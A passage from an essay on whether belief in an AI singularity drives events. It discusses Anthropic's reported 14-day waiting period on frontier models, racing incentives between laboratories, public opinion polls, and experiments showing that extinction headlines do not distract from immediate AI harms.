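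A waiting period is easier to check. Also on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

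In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day waiting period absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the driver needs to stop. He now says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days add up to only twelve weeks.

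That is a fair criticism of the rule's effect on a slow process, but a fixed delay has a larger proportional effect on a fast one. The two-week wait would add about a quarter to the time for a new generation that otherwise took two months, but it would triple the time for one that took a week. The rule still applies to only one company, and older models can go on doing research during the wait.

The laboratories in the second version of the example would both gain from an agreement not to race, but each would gain more by racing while the other kept its promise. This gives Altman a good reason to ask for common limits, and Amodei a good reason to want legislation. It also explains why believing in a runaway doesn't reliably produce restraint. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, so his belief leads him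 to slow down a little but carry on.

Fisher and Severini quote a less generous explanation from the investor Marc Andreessen, a founder of the firm that interviewed Altman. He wrote in 2023 that some chief executives who warn about AI want regulation to protect them from new competitors. A limit on AI could have that effect whatever its supporters intend.

If limits prevented a singularity, people might conclude that the danger had never been real. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits, and when little failed on January 1, 2000, many people decided that the warnings had been foolish. Some of the work was probably unnecessary, but nobody could test what would have failed without it.

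### Whether people give up

A person who thinks the outcome is fated has no reason to act. Amodei recalls people who spoke of building AI as if it were a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He objects that the chance depends on how people build and govern AI. He is surely right, though people who have decided to build AI also have a motive to believe this.

Research on religious expectations offers some evidence that they can make people passive. In 2013 the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce reported that Americans who expected the Second Coming were less likely than others to support government action on climate change, even after allowing for party and other differences. This fits the idea that people invest less in a world they expect to end, but it is only a correlation.

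Warnings about AI have not led to a lasting public movement either, according to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and campaigning. They say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. None of these explanations requires fatalism, since someone who avoids a frightening subject may never have considered whether it is inevitable.

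The public doesn't seem resigned to a singularity. Pollsters rarely ask about it by name, but in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to artificial minds, the median American adult expected sentient AI within five years, and 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In a YouGov poll that April, 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Although these polls are more than three years old and agreeing with a ban takes no effort, people who thought the outcome was settled would have had little reason to support one.

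### What stories of extinction do to opinion

Critics of the singularity story often worry more about distraction than despair. People thinking about the end of humanity may neglect the harm that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The February experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the May experiment had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the June experiment had 4,800 in the United States.

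Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about catastrophic risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten all the texts in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. A control group read nothing. All four groups then rated the possible effects of AI.

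The table shows the effect of the catastrophic headlines compared with no headlines. The last column is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference this large, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. A lower number means stronger evidence.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could cause existential harm | first | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
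| | third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | first | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years | second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

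Reading about extinction made people more worried about it, by about 7 percent of the length of the five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. The only result that suggests distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

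This is good evidence against the simple version of the complaint, but it doesn't settle the version about politics. A participant can raise both ratings at once, whereas a parliament has limited time, so debating superintelligence can leave less time for biased hiring software. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of hearing that a singularity is near.

### If the belief changed and the money stayed

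Nobody can run Biggs's test on the singularity as a whole, because that would require a second world where nobody had heard of it. Biggs describes ways to approximate that comparison in other settings. Psychologists have told teachers that randomly chosen pupils were especially promising, then compared those pupils with the rest at the end of the year. Economic historians check whether a bank's finances and the state of the economy predicted its failure. If they did not, panic is a plausible cause.

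An economist could do the same with AI investment by predicting each year's spending from the previous year's revenue, the price of chips and the measured progress of the models, and then seeing how much is left unexplained. Belief could account for some of the remainder, as could anything else the economist had not measured.

Belief in a singularity probably made a real difference when Thiel's fund backed DeepMind, because the company had almost nothing to sell and little evidence that its research would work. Most of the money arrived after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when even an investor who had never heard of a singularity could see a popular product. By then, belief may have been more a result of events than a cause of them. Without the early believers, Google and others might have built similar systems some years later, since they had commercial reasons to improve search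 and translation.

Biggs also doubts one of Merton's main examples. Merton argued that white Americans denied Black children a decent education because they thought those children less intelligent, and that the poor schooling then made the belief seem true. Biggs suspects that the belief was mostly an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have improved the children's schooling. Claims of inevitability could likewise be an excuse, since a company that wants the profits from AI has a strong incentive to say that someone else would build it anyway.

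Two future events would help show whether belief in a singularity drives spending on AI. If AI stopped improving for several years and the laboratories' backers kept funding them because they still expected a singularity, belief would be the likely cause of the spending. If a leading laboratory publicly gave up on the singularity but kept buying as many chips, the belief would have mattered much less than its critics and believers suppose.
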